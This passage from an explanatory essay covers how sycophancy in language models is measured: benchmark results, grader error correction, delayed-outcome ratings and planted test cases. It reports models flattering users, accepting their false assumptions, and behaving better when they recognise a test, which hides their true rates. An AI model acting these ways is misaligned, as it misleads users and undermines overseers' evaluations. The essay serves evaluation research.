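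A model can also show little of one kind of sycophancy and a lot of another. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, GPT-5 was the least likely of the 11 models to give vague answers to general requests for advice, but the most likely to accept a user's unfounded assumptions. Averaging the two scores would hide the second result, which matters more to someone whose question starts from a mistake.

Separate measures also let developers reduce one fault and check whether the others change. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of replies, rewarding the less validating one wherever human advisers had not validated the person. When users asked for general advice, the original model validated them 59 percentage points more often than people did, and the trained model did so 12 points less often than people. But the rate at which it accepted users' assumptions fell only from 30 points above the human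 rate to 27. Training another copy to be more direct raised the share of quarrels in which it cleared both parties from 68% to 75%.

Atwell and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama 3.2 1B to give more consistent probabilities. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had become almost as responsive to anyone else's opinion as to the user's. Developers can make progress on a fault once they can measure it, but they also need to keep measuring the faults they aren't trying to fix.

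### Model graders and models that recognise a test

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers often have another AI model grade them. *ELEPHANT* used GPT-4o to check whether each reply was validating, vague or accepting of the user's assumptions. Three human experts labelled 450 examples, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on every measure.

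That is good enough to find large differences but can distort the rates. If the grader correctly identifies 83% of sycophantic replies and 83% of acceptable ones, then

measured rate = 0.83 × true rate + 0.17 × (1 − true rate)

A model with a true rate of 20% will appear to have a rate of 30%, and one with a true rate of 80% will appear to have 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 40. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, but the correction fails if the grader is more lenient with some models than others.

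Yu and Rau had four models grade replies at five levels, from critical to glorifying. The models ranked the levels in the same order as people did, but their scores were calibrated differently. Each model graded every reply 100 times, which reduces random error but not any bias in the grader. Model graders are therefore safer for ranking replies than for deciding when praise becomes excessive.

Rehani and colleagues also found that model graders could reliably tell sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. But this was an easy test, because the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to flatter the user and others to challenge the user. A subtle change between two versions of a commercial chatbot would be harder to detect.

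Batzner and colleagues object that none of the measures they reviewed included how people perceived the replies, and recommend calling the result "agreeableness bias" unless researchers measure that perception. The objection is fair for flattery, which depends partly on how people perceive it, but matters less for factual questions. If a user's wrong suggestion makes a model abandon the right answer, the model has made a mistake whether or not anyone finds it sycophantic.

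A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 50% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test questions as tests, it will agree with the user on half of the remaining 40%, giving a measured rate of 20%. Adding more questions of the same kind would make this figure more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

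The wording of public tests can end up in training data, so testers can write fresh questions, hide them in realistic conversations and vary how the user objects. They should also test the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs from *ELEPHANT* to compare replies from chat websites with those from the programming interfaces that researchers usually test. As its title indicates, the results can differ even for the same model.

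### Ratings after the outcome

Some weaknesses of ratings come from asking too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to wait until people know what happened. They trained one version of a shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. An AI model played the customers and raters during training.

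The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one version or the other. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about it. They rated the assistant, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. The researchers also scored how well each person had done:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
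- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing, but they initially rated it as highly as the other one. By the formula for sample sizes, a study would need about 26 people per assistant to detect the difference in either actual benefit or later ratings. It would need about 6,200 per assistant to detect the difference in immediate ratings, which favours the worse assistant.

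This is strong evidence that delayed ratings can fix the problem when people learn the relevant facts. Those facts were easy to learn in the shop, because a screen is either 8K or it isn't, and the researchers told buyers straight away. But people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so if an assistant had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product, their later ratings would not have revealed it. Delayed ratings may therefore catch false praise but miss false discouragement, and training on them could make an assistant too cautious.

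Collecting delayed ratings from real users also takes time, and some users never reply. Simulated outcomes avoid both problems. Liang and colleagues argue that simulation can work even when the AI's own model of the world supplies the outcomes, because the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing the product more attractively. But a simulation can include only information the model has. If the model lacks information about a medicine's dangerous side effect, both its advice and the simulated outcome will omit it.

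Training on later ratings also had some benefits outside the shop. It raised accuracy on a set of questions about false information from the original model's 44% to 50%, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 43%. Measured sycophancy fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%, so this method shouldn't replace tests designed to detect sycophancy.

### Comparisons, experts and planted cases

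Ratings are also more informative when people have an alternative to compare, as the paired eyeglass trials showed. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one of two answers 55% of the time, but the answer they prefer may be wrong. Comparisons work best when the alternative exposes the first answer's mistake, for example by explaining it.

Experts with time and tools can find faults that users miss, but having them check more than a sample is impractical. Experts in the Chatbot Arena study took three to five minutes per battle. At that rate, one person would need 8 to 13 hours to check 160 battles, and checking all of the roughly 240,000 votes collected by January 2024 would have taken at least 12,000 hours.

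Expertise alone isn't enough, since biased predictions misled hospital clinicians too. Experts should write down their own answer before they see the tool's, so that a persuasive wrong answer is less likely to sway them. They should also record what evidence would change their verdict. These steps take longer than asking whether an answer looks right, but an expert who only asks that is doing much the same thing as an ordinary rater.

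A company can test its raters by giving them cases with known answers. For example, it could show volunteers a mixture of right and wrong tax answers, without saying which were which, and count how many of each they approved. If they approved 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the company would need about 200 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Approval rates that close would show that a high approval rate was weak evidence that the tax answers were correct.

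The same method works for model graders. If a grader flags 83% of planted sycophantic replies and 17% of planted acceptable ones, and then flags 30% of a new chatbot's replies, the corrected rate is

(0.30 − 0.17) / (0.83 − 0.17) = 20%

Planted cases are easy to use once someone has written them, but deliberate errors are often too obvious, which makes raters look better at catching mistakes than they are. The best planted cases are probably real mistakes that experts have already found, mixed with some very similar right answers. Companies need to replace the cases regularly, before raters recognise them or developers tune their tools to them. They also shouldn't plant wrong answers in advice to real customers, who might act on them.

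### Where to keep using satisfaction

Companies should still ask users about what they can judge, such as whether glasses are comfortable or a condolence letter has the right tone. Satisfaction also helps predict whether people will keep using a tool, which matters because an accurate tool does little good if nobody uses it.

Complaints are useful for deciding what to check first. In the example of the chatbot that gets 70% of tax questions right, users would be dissatisfied with 130 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those would be wrong. Someone with time to check 100 answers would find about 46 mistakes by choosing from the complaints, compared with 30 by choosing at random. But the other 240 wrong answers would have satisfied their users, so the company should also check a random sample of all answers.
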